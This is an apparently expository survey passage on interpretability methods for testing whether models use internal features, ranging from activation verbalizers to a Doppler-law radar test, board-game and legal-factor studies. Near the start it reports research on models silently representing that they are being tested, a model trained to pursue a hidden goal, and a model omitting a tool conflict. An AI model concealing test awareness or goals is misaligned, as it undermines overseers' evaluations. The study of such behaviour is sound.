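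This is good evidence that the model uses information about the reward, but it doesn't establish that the model took even numbers to be penalized. Without the formula, the model always gives an odd number, so an edit that only erased the information about the reward would have the same result. The behaviour also depended on small details of the prompt, and the experiment could not be reproduced through Anthropic's public interface.

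Both experiments have the same weakness as the Golden Gate example, because they test a direction that the reconstructor produces from text. Suppose the description "the model is planning a line about a pilot" is false. Changing "pilot" to "nurse" might still give a direction that makes the model write about nurses. A successful edit therefore supports the original description only if there is separate evidence that the description was true.

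#### Checking descriptions by other means

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such evidence in several ways. In one case, a calculation tool returned 492 for a problem whose correct answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. In a separate analysis, they estimated which SAE latents contributed to the reported answer. A latent for numbers ending in 91, which was active while the model read the problem, contributed more than one for the tool's 92. Of all their tests, this analysis comes closest to showing that the model used a feature, because it concerns an unmodified run and doesn't rely on the verbalizer.

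Deleting a true claim from a description worsened the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to judge individual claims. This tests whether a claim reflects the activation, but not whether the model uses what the claim describes.

Their largest set of tests concerned evaluation awareness, meaning that a model represents its situation as a test. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. More than 5% of transcripts met this criterion in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its written output. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions also met it, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

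As expected, the measure also rose when they steered the model towards representing a test and fell when they steered it away. More realistic prompts lowered it or left it unchanged. These results support the claim that the descriptions track evaluation awareness, at least roughly, but they don't show that awareness changed what the model did in those evaluations. Showing that would require altering the awareness alone and checking whether the model's behavior changed.

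The verbalizer is a full language model, unlike a linear probe, so it could infer things from the activation that the model under study never computed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also can't tell which part of an activation led to a given sentence. They recommend using the descriptions to form hypotheses and testing those by other methods. In an experiment with a model trained to pursue a hidden goal, automated investigators found the goal more often when they had the descriptions, while SAEs did not reliably help.

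## A physical law as the standard: the Doppler test

A test for faithful use needs a rule that gives the right answer in every case it covers. Laws of physics provide such rules for continuous quantities such as speed. *LAWFUL* (Chen, Parker and Arora, 2026) tests a neural network against the Doppler law of radar. The name stands for "Law-Aligned Witness for Faithful Use of Latents", where "latents" means internal quantities in general. The network is a small transformer, not a language model, that turns motion capture (the recorded positions of markers on a moving person) into radar spectra. The study uses no sparse autoencoder.

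### The radar model and its law

In *MoCap2Radar*, Chen, Parker and Arora (2025) built a transformer that predicts radar spectra from motion capture, because radar recordings of people are scarcer than motion capture. The model has 3.2 million parameters. It takes the positions of 53 markers over 256 frames, or about one second, and predicts how much radar power returns at each frequency. One part of the transformer compares markers within a frame, and a later part compares frames.

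The Doppler law relates the frequency shift f of a radar echo to the motion of whatever reflects it:

f = 2v/λ

Here λ is the radar's wavelength and v is the radial velocity, the speed at which the reflecting object moves along the line of sight. At 5.8 GHz, the wavelength is about 5.2 cm, so a body part moving at 1 metre per second shifts the echo by about 39 Hz. Reversing the motion reverses the sign of the shift, and sideways motion causes no shift.

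The training data don't include v or f as separate variables. The model also can't determine velocity from a single frame, so it has to compare positions at different times.

### Putting the model and the law on one scale

The model predicts a spectrum from marker positions, while the Doppler law gives frequencies from velocities. LAWFUL makes the model and the law comparable with two conversions, called bridges. The input bridge computes each marker's radial velocity from the change in its distance to the radar. The output bridge reduces the predicted spectrum to its centroid, the average frequency weighted by power. If a spectrum has a power of 3 at 20 Hz and 1 at 40 Hz, the centroid is 25 Hz. The centroid given by the law is an average of the markers' Doppler frequencies, with more weight for larger body parts.

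Chen and colleagues then create counterfactual recordings by multiplying the radial part of every marker's movement by a factor α and leaving the sideways part unchanged. A factor of 0.5 halves the radial velocity, 0 removes it and −1 reverses it. They apply both the model and the law to the altered motion.

For each α, they summarise the model's response as a slope over all windows of the recording:

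m(α) = Σ (original centroid × altered centroid) / Σ (original centroid)²

Suppose two windows have original centroids of 10 and 20 Hz, and these become 5 and 11 Hz when α is 0.5. The slope is (50 + 220)/500 = 0.54, close to the 0.5 that the law requires. The consistency score compares the model's slopes with those of the law over all the factors tested:

M = 1 − Σ (m_model − m_law)² / Σ (m_law − average m_law)²

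When the factors are 0, 0.5 and 1, the law's slopes are also 0, 0.5 and 1, and the denominator is 0.25 + 0 + 0.25 = 0.5.

| Model's slopes | Sum of squared errors | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.5, 1 (perfect) | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 (stuck at the average) | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 (ignores the change) | 1.25 | −1.5 |

A score of 1 is the maximum, but there is no minimum.

The consistency score measures how far the response departs from the law over a continuous range, whereas interchange accuracy counts matching answers. The researcher has to state the range in advance. Chen and colleagues call it the domain of validity and set it at −1.16 to 1.16. The 1.16 is the ratio of the highest radial speed the radar can resolve, 2.6 metres per second, to the highest average speed of the body in the training data, 2.24 metres per second.

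### Finding the circuit

The unaltered model scored 0.988 on random walks that it had not trained on. To find out which parts produce this result, Chen and colleagues divided the model into 18 components, namely eight attention heads and one MLP in each of its two parts. They patched activations from the altered recording into a run on the original one, in two ways:

- For sufficiency, they patched only the circuit. The sufficiency loss is 0.988 minus the resulting score, and it should be close to zero.
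- For necessity, they patched everything except the circuit. The necessity loss is calculated in the same way and should be large.

A circuit meets the standard at a level τ, such as 0.9, if its sufficiency loss is at most (1 − τ) × 0.988 and its necessity loss is at least τ × 0.988. It must also contain no superfluous components. The search adds whichever component most reduces the sufficiency loss, then removes any that have become superfluous. Chen and colleagues measured necessity only after the search.

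The controls patch the same components with activations from an unrelated moment in the altered recording.

| Components in the circuit | Sufficiency loss | Control | Necessity loss | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.49 | 1.82 | 1.89 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 2.11 | 2.43 | 1.29 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 2.39 | 3.08 | 2.17 |
| 6 | 0.18 | 2.52 | 3.19 | 2.03 |
| 9 | 0.09 | 3.05 | 3.50 | 3.23 |

Nine of the 18 components recover 91% of the original score. Seven of these are in the part that compares frames, including all three components of the smallest circuit.

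#### Scaling beyond the valid range and sideways

Within the valid range, the full model's slope closely follows the law. The nine-component circuit follows it most closely when α is between 0 and 1. When α is negative, the circuit departs from the law earlier than the full model does, so components outside the circuit may help to reverse the sign. Beyond the valid range, both depart from the law, possibly because the radar cannot resolve such speeds, because the training data contain none, or both.

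Under the law, sideways movement should have no effect. To test this, Chen and colleagues removed all radial movement and scaled only the sideways movement. The model's response stayed small throughout, as the law requires, although they show this only in a plot and give no score. When α is 0, the body stands still and the shift should be exactly zero. The full model predicts zero, the circuit is slightly off, and the other nine components are far off.

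#### How the circuit obtains velocity

Linear probes explained only 2% of the variance in radial velocity (an R² of 0.019) just before the model compares frames. Probes on single heads in the circuit reached an R² of at most 0.213, but a probe on all the circuit's heads together reached 0.761. A probe on the MLP that follows reached 0.556, which fell to 0.0004 when Chen and colleagues replaced the attention output with its average. This MLP therefore passes on velocity information from the heads.

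An attention head's pattern determines which frames it reads from, and its values are the information it takes from them. Patching only the patterns of the circuit's heads gave a sufficiency loss of 0.35, compared with 1.31 for patching only the values. Chen and colleagues infer that the model measures velocity by comparing frames and adapts the time between them to the speed of the motion, using shorter gaps for faster motion.

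Two heads fit this account, because one mostly attends to the earliest frames in the window and the other to the latest. But a network that always compared the same two frames would respond to changes in the values, so the patching result matters more than the average attention maps. A more direct test would check whether the gap between the attended frames shrinks as α rises.

### Weighing the Doppler result

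The necessity condition is easy to meet because the score has no lower limit. If the slope stays at 1 for every α from −1.16 to 1.16, the score is about −2.2 and the loss is about 3.2. At τ = 0.9 the condition requires a loss of only 0.89.

We can work out how much of the response the rest of the model could still carry. If it carries a share s, its slope is 1 + s(α − 1), and its score over this range is about:

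M = 1 − 3.23(1 − s)²

The condition at τ = 0.9 holds for any s up to about 0.47, so a circuit could count as 90% necessary even if the other components alone could produce nearly half of the response. All five necessity controls also exceed the thresholds for their circuits.

The nine-component circuit does better than the condition requires. Its necessity loss of 3.50 is slightly worse than no response, so the other nine components contribute almost nothing useful to the scaling response. Because those components hardly affect the response, patching them from the wrong moment makes little difference, which is why the necessity control comes so close, at 3.23. That control is therefore uninformative for this circuit, but the sufficiency control, at 3.05 against 0.09, clearly shows that the circuit needs activations from the matching moment. Neither control uses other sets of components, and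 comparing the circuit with random sets of nine would show how unusual its 91% is.

The score tests whether frequency is proportional to velocity, but not whether the constant of proportionality is 2/λ. The slope compares the model with its own original output, so a model that always predicted half the correct frequency could still score 1.

Averaging can also hide errors. Suppose two windows both start at 10 Hz and should fall to 5 Hz when α is 0.5. If the model predicts 0 Hz for one and 10 Hz for the other, the slope is still 0.5, although both predictions are wrong. Chen, Parker and Arora (2026) tested the same architecture earlier in *What Physics do Data-Driven MoCap-to-Radar Models Learn?* and found that reversing the motion gave the expected sign in only about 70% of frames, where chance is 50%.

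That study used an earlier form of the score, covering factors from 0.1 to 1. A simple network without attention scored 0.654 on it, even though the correlation between its centroids and the correct ones was only 0.01. The network is probably close to linear, so scaling its input scales its output, whether or not that output is correct. The paper calls its measures "necessary but not sufficient" for physical consistency.

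Prediction error cannot replace such measures. Disabling attention between frames in one of the transformers raised its error only from 4.8 to 4.9 dB but lowered the correlation with the correct centroids from 0.93 to 0.30.

The valid range extends only 16% beyond the highest average speed in training, so it provides little evidence about much faster motion. Its limits are approximate because they are based on the body's average speed, and a swinging leg moves faster. The range reflects the limits of the radar, and the law itself holds far beyond it.

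The probe result needs a point of comparison as well. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes placing a probe's R² between a floor, which simple inputs can already achieve, and a ceiling, which the full input allows:

share recovered = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In one of Garg's models, R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 on new data, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, so the share recovered hardly changed (78% to 82%). For radial velocity, the ceiling should be near 1 because the positions determine the velocity. With a floor of 0.02, an R² of 0.761 would recover 76% of the possible gain. If a linear probe on the raw positions over the whole window already reached 0.7, using that score as the floor would reduce the share to 20%. LAWFUL does not report the score of such a probe.

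Chen and colleagues also decoded velocity from the nine components outside the circuit, with an R² of 0.347. These components hardly contribute to the response, so this is another example of information that can be decoded but is little used. The study covers one linear law, one small model and uniform changes to whole-body motion. According to the earlier paper, the recordings came from a single participant.

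### Physical quantities that a model can ignore

The radar model's output depends directly on velocity, so the model needs it. *The Objective Decides* (Liao and Cao, 2026) studies conserved quantities, which stay constant as a system moves and which a model may not need. Liao and Cao trained a network to predict a pendulum's next state from its current one. A linear probe recovered the pendulum's energy almost perfectly from the activations (R² = 1.00).

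They then replaced the energy reading with its value from another state, as in a single-direction interchange. If the network used the energy, a larger change in energy should have produced a larger change in the prediction. The correlation between the two changes was −0.01, and replacing the energy reading affected the prediction less than changing a random direction did. The network can compute the next position and velocity from the current ones without using the energy.

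Adding an output trained to predict the pendulum's highest point, which depends on its energy, raised the correlation to 0.97, although the activations were the same as before. This is not very surprising, because an output trained to report something equivalent to energy has to use energy. But it shows that the same direction can be irrelevant to one output and essential to another, so any claim about use has to be about a specific output.

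Liao and Cao acknowledge that editing a single direction can also miss a quantity that a network stores more than once. Their strongest evidence that the distinction matters comes from a set of models from which probes all decoded the target perfectly. The causal measure predicted these models' accuracy on unfamiliar data with a correlation of 0.97, while the probe scores could not predict it because they were identical.

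### Planetary orbits and the inductive-bias probe

A model can predict a system accurately without following the law that a physicist would use. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on simulated planetary orbits. Its predictions of new orbits had an R² above 0.9999. To find out whether it had learned Newtonian mechanics, they developed the inductive-bias probe, which measures how a model generalises from a few examples. Despite its name, it is not a classifier on activations. For a system with a limited number of states, such as a board game, it works as follows:

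1. Define the state behind each input. In a board game, different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, which is the state.
2. Create many small datasets in which the output depends only on the state, for example by assigning each board 0 or 1 at random.
3. Train a separate copy of the model further on each dataset, and have it predict the output for new inputs.
4. Check whether the copies treat inputs with the same state alike and distinguish inputs with different states.

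An orbit's state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues compared the transformer with a predictor that received this state directly. The transformer often made similar predictions for very different states, and different predictions for similar ones.

They also trained it further to predict the force of gravity and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from the predictor that received the true state.

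#### Why the orbit model failed

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of this failure to the way the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. The initial token vectors contained no information about which bins were neighbours, and the model learned this only roughly. The best linear estimate of position from the trained vectors had an R² of 0.86, which leaves too much error to compute distances well.

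Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on continuous coordinates, adding noise to the inputs to keep small errors from accumulating. They then varied how many past positions the models could use.

| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

A model given a long history of positions can fit an ellipse to the orbit and continue the curve, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did. Two positions are too few to fit the curve, so a model given only those has to compute how gravity changes the motion from one moment to the next. The models with long histories predicted orbits more accurately but represented force less precisely.

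This evidence comes only from linear probes. An interchange test could show whether the models use what they encode. If the two-position model uses force, replacing its encoded force with the one from another orbit should bend its predicted path by the amount Newton's law predicts.

#### Whether further training distorts the result

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object to the inductive-bias probe because training a model further changes its activations and may destroy the knowledge that the researcher wants to measure. When they repeated the orbit experiment, a linear probe on the unchanged model recovered the inverse-square pattern of gravity with a correlation above 0.90, but the correlation was only about 0.05 after further training. The deeper layers had changed most, discarding speed and distance and relying on constants such as mass.

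Further training can also make a model look better than it is. Internò and colleagues found that, for a simulated supernova, the adapted model predicted energy well even though the original had failed to learn the dynamics.

The objection weakens the conclusion that the original model had no trace of Newton's law. It does not show that the model used the law, since a force that can be read from the model can be as irrelevant to its output as the pendulum's energy. Vafa and colleagues were also asking a different question, whether the model would apply the law to a new task. If further training on a small dataset erases the law, a model adapted that way still does not apply it.

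### Board games

Othello-GPT, a model trained on lists of Othello moves, is the best-known case in which a sequence model seems to use a hidden state. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the main experiment, in which researchers edited the board that a probe had found in the activations, and the model then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. The first probes were non-linear. Later work found a linear code that labels each square "mine" or "yours" depending on whose turn it is, which a search restricted to "black" and "white" would have missed. Edits along the "mine" and "yours" directions had the same effect as the earlier edits.

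The model also gives little probability to illegal moves. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the total probability of illegal moves rises during a game but peaks at 7.1%. Linear probes could distinguish legal moves from three kinds of violation: playing on an occupied square, failing to enclose the opponent's discs, and playing out of turn. Detecting illegal moves from how far the activations shifted between moves gave an AUC of about 0.68 on the original activations and 0.75 on those of the best of eight sparse autoencoders. These results show what can be decoded from the activations, and Cao and colleagues leave causal tests to future work.

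Results from Vafa and colleagues' probe are less favourable. On scales where 1 is perfect, their Othello transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different ones. A transformer with no previous training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained models tended to group boards that had the same legal next moves. This grouping is enough for predicting legal moves, but it is a shortcut if the goal is to represent the whole board. A model could follow the rules in every game and still do poorly on this probe, so the result doesn't rule out faithful use for the model's original task.

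#### Searching for illegal chess moves

A direct way to test whether a model follows rules is to search for cases where it breaks them. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 transformers on lists of chess moves. On test games, those trained on the largest datasets predicted legal moves 99.75–99.98% of the time. The researchers then had each model play against an opponent that always chose the legal move most likely to draw an illegal reply.

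None of the 24 models passed this test. A model trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 97% of the games against this opponent. One trained on 16 million human games did so in about 39% of games, and in 86% when the games began with 60 random moves, which made them unlike its training data. Many models also became unreliable once games ran past the maximum length in training, although the rules of chess do not change with the length of the game.

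Linear probes could read the board from these models. Balogh and Jelasity looked at illegal moves the models made against an opponent that tried to confuse the probe. In the models trained on the largest datasets, only 2–19% of those moves would have been legal on the board the probe read, so most of the errors did not come from a misread board.

They conclude that the decoded board has little causal role in most of the models. But their probes read the last layer, and the model may have used the board earlier. BERT similarly retained a noun's grammatical number in late layers where that information was no longer needed. The Othello result came from editing an intermediate layer, so the two findings are compatible.

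### Applying the method to language models

There is some evidence that language models represent physical quantities without special training. *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning* (2025) gave language models a series of measurements from a moving system and had them continue it. Some activations correlated with energy, and the correlation grew stronger as the series got longer. An attribution method also linked the predicted numbers more strongly to directions that correlated more with energy. It did not show this pattern for displacement, which the input states directly. A stronger test than attribution would be changing the represented energy and comparing the resulting predictions with the equations of motion.

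LAWFUL's procedure can also be used outside radar. For the loan model, a researcher could vary the applicant's age from 10 to 30 in steps, keep the rest of the application fixed, and compare the answers with the bank's rule. The answer should change abruptly at 18 rather than linearly with age, so she should report errors at each age and look closely at 17 and 18. A slope could look good even if the model changed its answer at 21. She could then patch the "minor" latent from each version into one original application to measure how much of the response passes through it.

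As a counterpart to the sideways-motion test, the researcher can also change facts that the rule makes irrelevant, such as the applicant's name, and check that the answer stays the same. She would state the test's domain of validity in advance, specifying which incomes, loan sizes and application lengths it covers. The chess results suggest that she should also search for failures within that domain and include applications longer than those in the training data.

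The input bridge is harder to transfer. A formula gives radial velocity from any set of marker positions, and an applicant's age can be calculated from two dates. Most properties of a text, including the criteria that courts use, have no such formula, so people have to judge whether each altered text changes the property and nothing else.

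## Legal factors and legal judgments inside language models

Legal scholars have written down many criteria that people can apply to a text but no formula can decide, such as whether a company protected its secrets. A legal factor is a stereotyped pattern of facts that tends to favour one side of a dispute. The best-known list comes from CATO, a 1990s program for teaching students to argue from earlier cases. Its 26 factors, numbered F1 to F27 with no F9, cover US trade-secret disputes, in which a company (the plaintiff) claims that someone else (the defendant) took its confidential information.

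| Favours the plaintiff | Favours the defendant |
|---|---|
| F2: defendant paid plaintiff's employee to bring the information | F1: plaintiff disclosed the information in negotiations |
| F4: defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement | F3: defendant's employee alone developed plaintiff's product |
| F6: plaintiff took security measures | F5: the agreement did not specify what was confidential |
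| F7: plaintiff's ex-employee brought materials along | F10: plaintiff told outsiders |
| F8: the information saved defendant time or money | F11: the information concerns customers and suppliers |
| F12: outsiders had to keep the information confidential | F16: reverse engineering could reveal the information |
| F13: the parties had a non-competition agreement | F17: defendant developed its product independently |
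| F14: defendant used restricted materials | F19: plaintiff took no security measures |
| F15: only plaintiff made the product | F20: competitors knew the information |
| F18: the two products are identical | F23: plaintiff waived confidentiality |
| F21: defendant knew the information was confidential | F24: public sources had the information |
| F22: defendant used invasive techniques | F25: defendant did reverse-engineer the information |
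| F26: defendant used deception | F27: plaintiff disclosed the information in public |

A factor favours one side without deciding the case, so a plaintiff with no security measures can still win if the defendant used deception. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues, 2025) turns arguments from factors into rules that a program can check. One rule defines a distinction, which is a difference that weakens an earlier case as a precedent. A distinction is either a factor favouring the earlier case's winner that the new case lacks, or a factor favouring the loser that only the new case has. For example, if a plaintiff won an earlier case that had F4 and F6, and the new case has F6 and F16, then F4 is a distinction because it favours the plaintiff, and F16 is one because it favours the defendant. F6 is not a distinction because both cases have it.

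Zhang and colleagues gave language models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, pairs of cases as lists of factors. The models were good at finding distinctions between the cases, but much worse when they also had to work out, from a diagram of legal concerns, which distinctions the other side could not explain away. On this harder task, they gave the right list for only 11–34% of pairs, depending on the model, though one missing or extra item made an answer wrong. Since the models were given the factors, their errors came from how they used them. A model that detects every factor in a text may therefore still reason badly with them.

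The difference between two factors can be small, as it is for F16 and F25. F16 applies when a product could be reverse engineered, meaning that someone could work out how it was made by studying it. F25 applies when the defendant did reverse engineer it, so F25 implies F16. If a defendant instead copied stolen drawings of a machine that anyone could have taken apart, F16 is present and F25 is absent. Texts about either factor use much the same words, so a latent that responds to those words will be active for both.

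### Finding the factors in activations

Zhang and Ashley looked for all 26 factors in Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 2B. They had a language model write passages of two to four sentences about one factor each, in varied industries and styles, because real cases usually contain several factors. A second model labelled every passage against all 26 definitions, and a third settled disagreements. Zhang and Ashley kept a passage only if the models confirmed its intended factor and any other factor they found followed from that one. This left 6,992 passages with a factor and 901 without.

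People then checked 220 of the passages without seeing the labels, and agreed with the models on 217. This is good evidence for the labels as a whole but weaker evidence for any single factor, because the sample had only eight passages per factor, and even eight correct labels out of eight are compatible with an error rate of about 30%. The filter also removed passages on which the models disagreed about the intended factor. Those borderline passages would have been the most useful for learning what a latent responds to.

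Zhang and Ashley used about half of the passages to fit the readouts and the other half to test them. At three layers of each model, they ranked the latents of a public SAE by how well their average activation separated passages with a factor from those without it. They then fitted readouts to the best latent and to the best five. The table gives the mean test AUC over the 26 factors at each model's middle layer.

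| Readout | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five random latents | 0.551 | 0.534 | 0.578 |
| Best latent | 0.944 | 0.954 | 0.950 |
| Best five latents | 0.986 | 0.988 | 0.986 |

Probes on the full activation vector reached an AUC of at least 0.998 for every factor at its best layer. A single latent did worst on F14, the use of restricted materials, with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.91. Using five latents raised these to about 0.97. In Qwen3-8B, the five best latents for 22 of the 26 factors stayed largely the same when Zhang and Ashley resampled the training passages.

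### Why these scores show only readability

A TF-IDF classifier, which used only counts of words and pairs of adjacent words and gave more weight to rare ones, also had a near-perfect AUC. A probe could therefore predict the factors from any representation that preserves the wording of these passages, whether or not the model represents anything legal. Some passages with and without a factor also differed in length, which a probe could use as another shortcut.

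The random latents are a weak baseline. Many latents are inactive on any given short passage, and the random sets included inactive ones, while the selected latents were the best of 16,000 to 65,000. A harder test would apply the same selection to an SAE with partly random components, as Korznikov and colleagues did for other properties.

Zhang and Ashley chose the best layer for each factor using the test passages, which inflates the best-layer scores. The effect is probably small, since the median advantage over the next-best layer was 0.011. It doesn't affect the table above, where every readout uses the middle layer.

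The two reverse-engineering factors, F16 and F25, give a more specific reason for doubt. In Qwen3-1.7B, the same latent, number 20148 at layer 7, was the best for both, with an AUC of 0.958 for F16 and 0.951 for F25. A latent can score this well for F25 without distinguishing it from F16, because passages about F16 make up only about 3.5% of the negative examples for F25. A readout that performed at chance on those passages and perfectly on the rest would have an AUC of about 0.98.

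The same arithmetic shows that the full activations distinguish the two factors in these passages. With an overall AUC of at least 0.998, a probe can misrank at most 0.2% of all pairs. Even if every misranked pair involved a passage about F16, the probe would have an AUC of at least about 0.93 on F25 against F16 alone. A probe can therefore detect the difference between "could" and "did" in the activations, but that difference may come from the wording, and latent 20148 may not encode it. Other related factors also share latents. Qwen3-8B and Gemma each had one latent that was the best readout for both information available from public sources (F24) and disclosure in a public forum (F27).

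Finally, Zhang and Ashley did not ask the models a legal question or change their activations, so the results cannot show that an output depends on any of these latents. They claim only that the information is readable, and they propose contrastive passages and interventions as next steps.

### A test for "no security measures"

F19 is a good candidate for such a test because its typical wording is easy to recognise, as in a corpus passage about files "on a shared drive with no access controls", and the criterion depends on who failed to protect what. Zhang and Ashley suggest passages in which someone other than the plaintiff took the security measures. The four short passages below build on that idea and use the matched-pair protocol described earlier. All four begin with "Alder is suing Birch for copying its glue formula."

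- **Alder unprotected:** Alder took no steps to keep its formulas secret. Birch locked up its formulas and made its staff sign confidentiality agreements.
- **Birch unprotected:** Birch took no steps to keep its formulas secret. Alder locked up its formulas and made its staff sign confidentiality agreements.
- **Open bench:** Alder's chemists left the recipe on an open bench. Every employee could read it, and Alder never asked any of them to keep quiet about it.
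- **Steel cabinet:** Alder's chemists kept the recipe in a steel cabinet. Two employees had the key, and Alder made both of them promise to keep quiet about it.

The "Alder unprotected" and "Birch unprotected" passages contain exactly the same words, so word counts can't separate them. Only word pairs that include a company's name differ, and these don't help a classifier that wasn't trained on those names. The sentence identifying the plaintiff has to come first because these models process text from left to right, so the activations at "took no steps" can reflect the plaintiff's failure only if that information appears earlier.

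The four passages distinguish a latent that tracks F19 from two likely impostors.

| Passage | F19 | Tracks F19 | Responds to typical wording | Responds to anyone's lack of protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder unprotected | Present | Active | Active | Active |
| Birch unprotected | Absent | Inactive | Active | Active |
| Open bench | Present | Active | Inactive | Active |
| Steel cabinet | Absent | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |

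A latent that activates on any company's lack of protection would have detected the right kind of fact, but in the wrong company. It could still score very well on the existing corpus, where the company without protection is normally the plaintiff.

A researcher would write perhaps 200 such sets with other companies and products, and have lawyers label them. She would also add passages that don't mention security at all. F19 doesn't apply to these passages, but without them, a latent that is inactive whenever a text mentions precautions could be mistaken for one that tracks F19.

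The researcher can next test whether an output depends on the latent. She could end each passage with "On security, the facts favour the" and compare the probabilities of "defendant" and "plaintiff". She should first check that the unedited model usually gets this right, because otherwise there is no use of the latent to explain. Suppose the log odds of "defendant" over "plaintiff" are 2.0 for "Alder unprotected" and −1.5 for "Birch unprotected". She runs the model on "Alder unprotected" but gives the latent the strengths it had at the same positions in "Birch unprotected", which requires company names with the same number of tokens. If the log odds fall to 0.6, the latent carried 1.4 of the 3.5 difference, or 40%. The reverse patch should raise the log odds of "defendant" for "Birch unprotected".

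The usual controls are that patching random latents should have little effect and that answers to unrelated questions, such as what product the companies are fighting over, should stay the same. If patching the latent changes nothing, she should repeat the test with the best five latents together.

Faithful use also requires a rule. The definition of a factor implies a weak one, which is that adding F19 to a case should never improve the plaintiff's chances, all else equal. A model whose output doesn't depend on F19 would also satisfy this rule, so the rule is useful only alongside evidence that F19 has some effect. The rule for distinctions is stricter. If the plaintiff won an earlier case that lacked F19 and the new case has it, F19 belongs on the list of distinctions. Patching out F19 should remove it from the model's list and leave every other entry in place.

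### Which phrases a verdict depends on

*Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested which phrases in a case description affect the verdict. Two senior lawyers picked ten phrases from each case, and 16 legal experts and volunteers classified them by majority vote as relevant, irrelevant or forbidden. Relevant phrases are direct reasons for the verdict, while irrelevant ones, such as the time of day, are not. Forbidden phrases would mislead, usually because they describe what someone else did.

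In one case, Andy chases Charlie with an axe and bites him. Bob then kills Charlie with a shovel. The question is what Andy is guilty of. The experts marked "bit" as relevant, "morning" as irrelevant, and "with a shovel" and "death" as forbidden.

To measure the phrases' effects, Chen and colleagues masked every possible combination of the ten, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of the text. For each version they recorded the model's score for the verdict, based on the log odds of its tokens. They then described the scores as a sum of interactions. An AND interaction contributes only when all the phrases in a set are present, and an OR interaction contributes when at least one is. With only AND interactions, the joint effect of two phrases is:

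I(a, b) = v(a, b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(none)

Here v is the score with only the named phrases visible. If the score is 0 with both phrases masked, 1.0 with only "bit", 0.5 with only "with an axe" and 2.0 with both, the joint effect is 0.5.

An AND interaction counts as reliable if it includes at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden one. The method splits an OR interaction's effect equally among its phrases and counts the relevant phrases' share as reliable. The final measure is the reliable share of the total interaction strength, ignoring signs.

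Chen and colleagues tested two general models and two legal ones, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 100 cases from each of several English and Chinese collections. They report that over half of the interactions were unsound, even though the verdicts looked correct. The reliable share of interaction strength varied widely between cases, from 30% to 87% in their detailed examples. For Andy's case, it was 41.5% in SaulLM-7B, an English legal model, and 44.5% in BAI-Law-13B, a Chinese one, though both gave a correct verdict.

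#### Is the decomposition faithful to the model?

Chen and colleagues base their claim of faithfulness on a theorem that the interactions sum to the model's score on each of the 1,024 versions. The theorem is true, but it would hold for any 1,024 numbers, including random ones, because AND interactions alone provide one adjustable term per version, which is always enough for an exact fit. The match therefore can't show that the model computes anything resembling these interactions.

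Adding OR interactions doubles the number of terms, so many different sums fit the model equally well, and they can give different reliable shares. Suppose a model's score is 1 if the input contains a relevant phrase, an irrelevant phrase or both, and 0 otherwise. A single OR interaction with strength 1 describes this exactly, and half of it is reliable. Three AND interactions also describe it exactly, with strengths of 1 for each phrase and −1 for the pair. The pair counts as reliable because it includes a relevant phrase, so the reliable share is now two thirds, even though the model is the same.

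Chen and colleagues choose the description with the smallest total strength, which here would be the OR interaction. Simplicity is a reasonable criterion. They also found that only about 0.5% of the possible interactions had a sizeable effect, and a short description that fits all the versions gives us some information about the model. But they trained the values that replace masked phrases to make the interactions sparse, so part of the simplicity may come from that training.

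The masked texts are also unlike anything a court would write, since the AND effect of a single phrase is calculated from one text with the other nine phrases masked and another with all ten masked. For Andy's case, the unsound effects in SaulLM included −1.04 for "death", +0.93 for "with a shovel" and +0.19 for "injuring". These three add up to +0.08, but they count as 2.16 of unsound strength because the measure ignores signs. Chen and colleagues treat such cancellation as a sign of noisy reasoning, but it could equally mean that the three phrases together hardly affected Andy's verdict.

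Changing the victim's occupation in another case gives better evidence. SaulLM was asked to name the crime when two men rob Andy at knifepoint. It answered "Robbery" when Andy was a judge, a lawyer or a policeman, but "Not mentioned" when he was a volunteer or a programmer. His occupation has no bearing on whether this was a robbery, so the model used it spuriously, and showing this requires no decomposition. The reliable share rose from 81.4% to 84.0% when Andy was changed from a judge to a volunteer, even though the model's answer became wrong. This measure can miss the problem partly because it counts an interaction between "a judge" and "belongings" as reliable.

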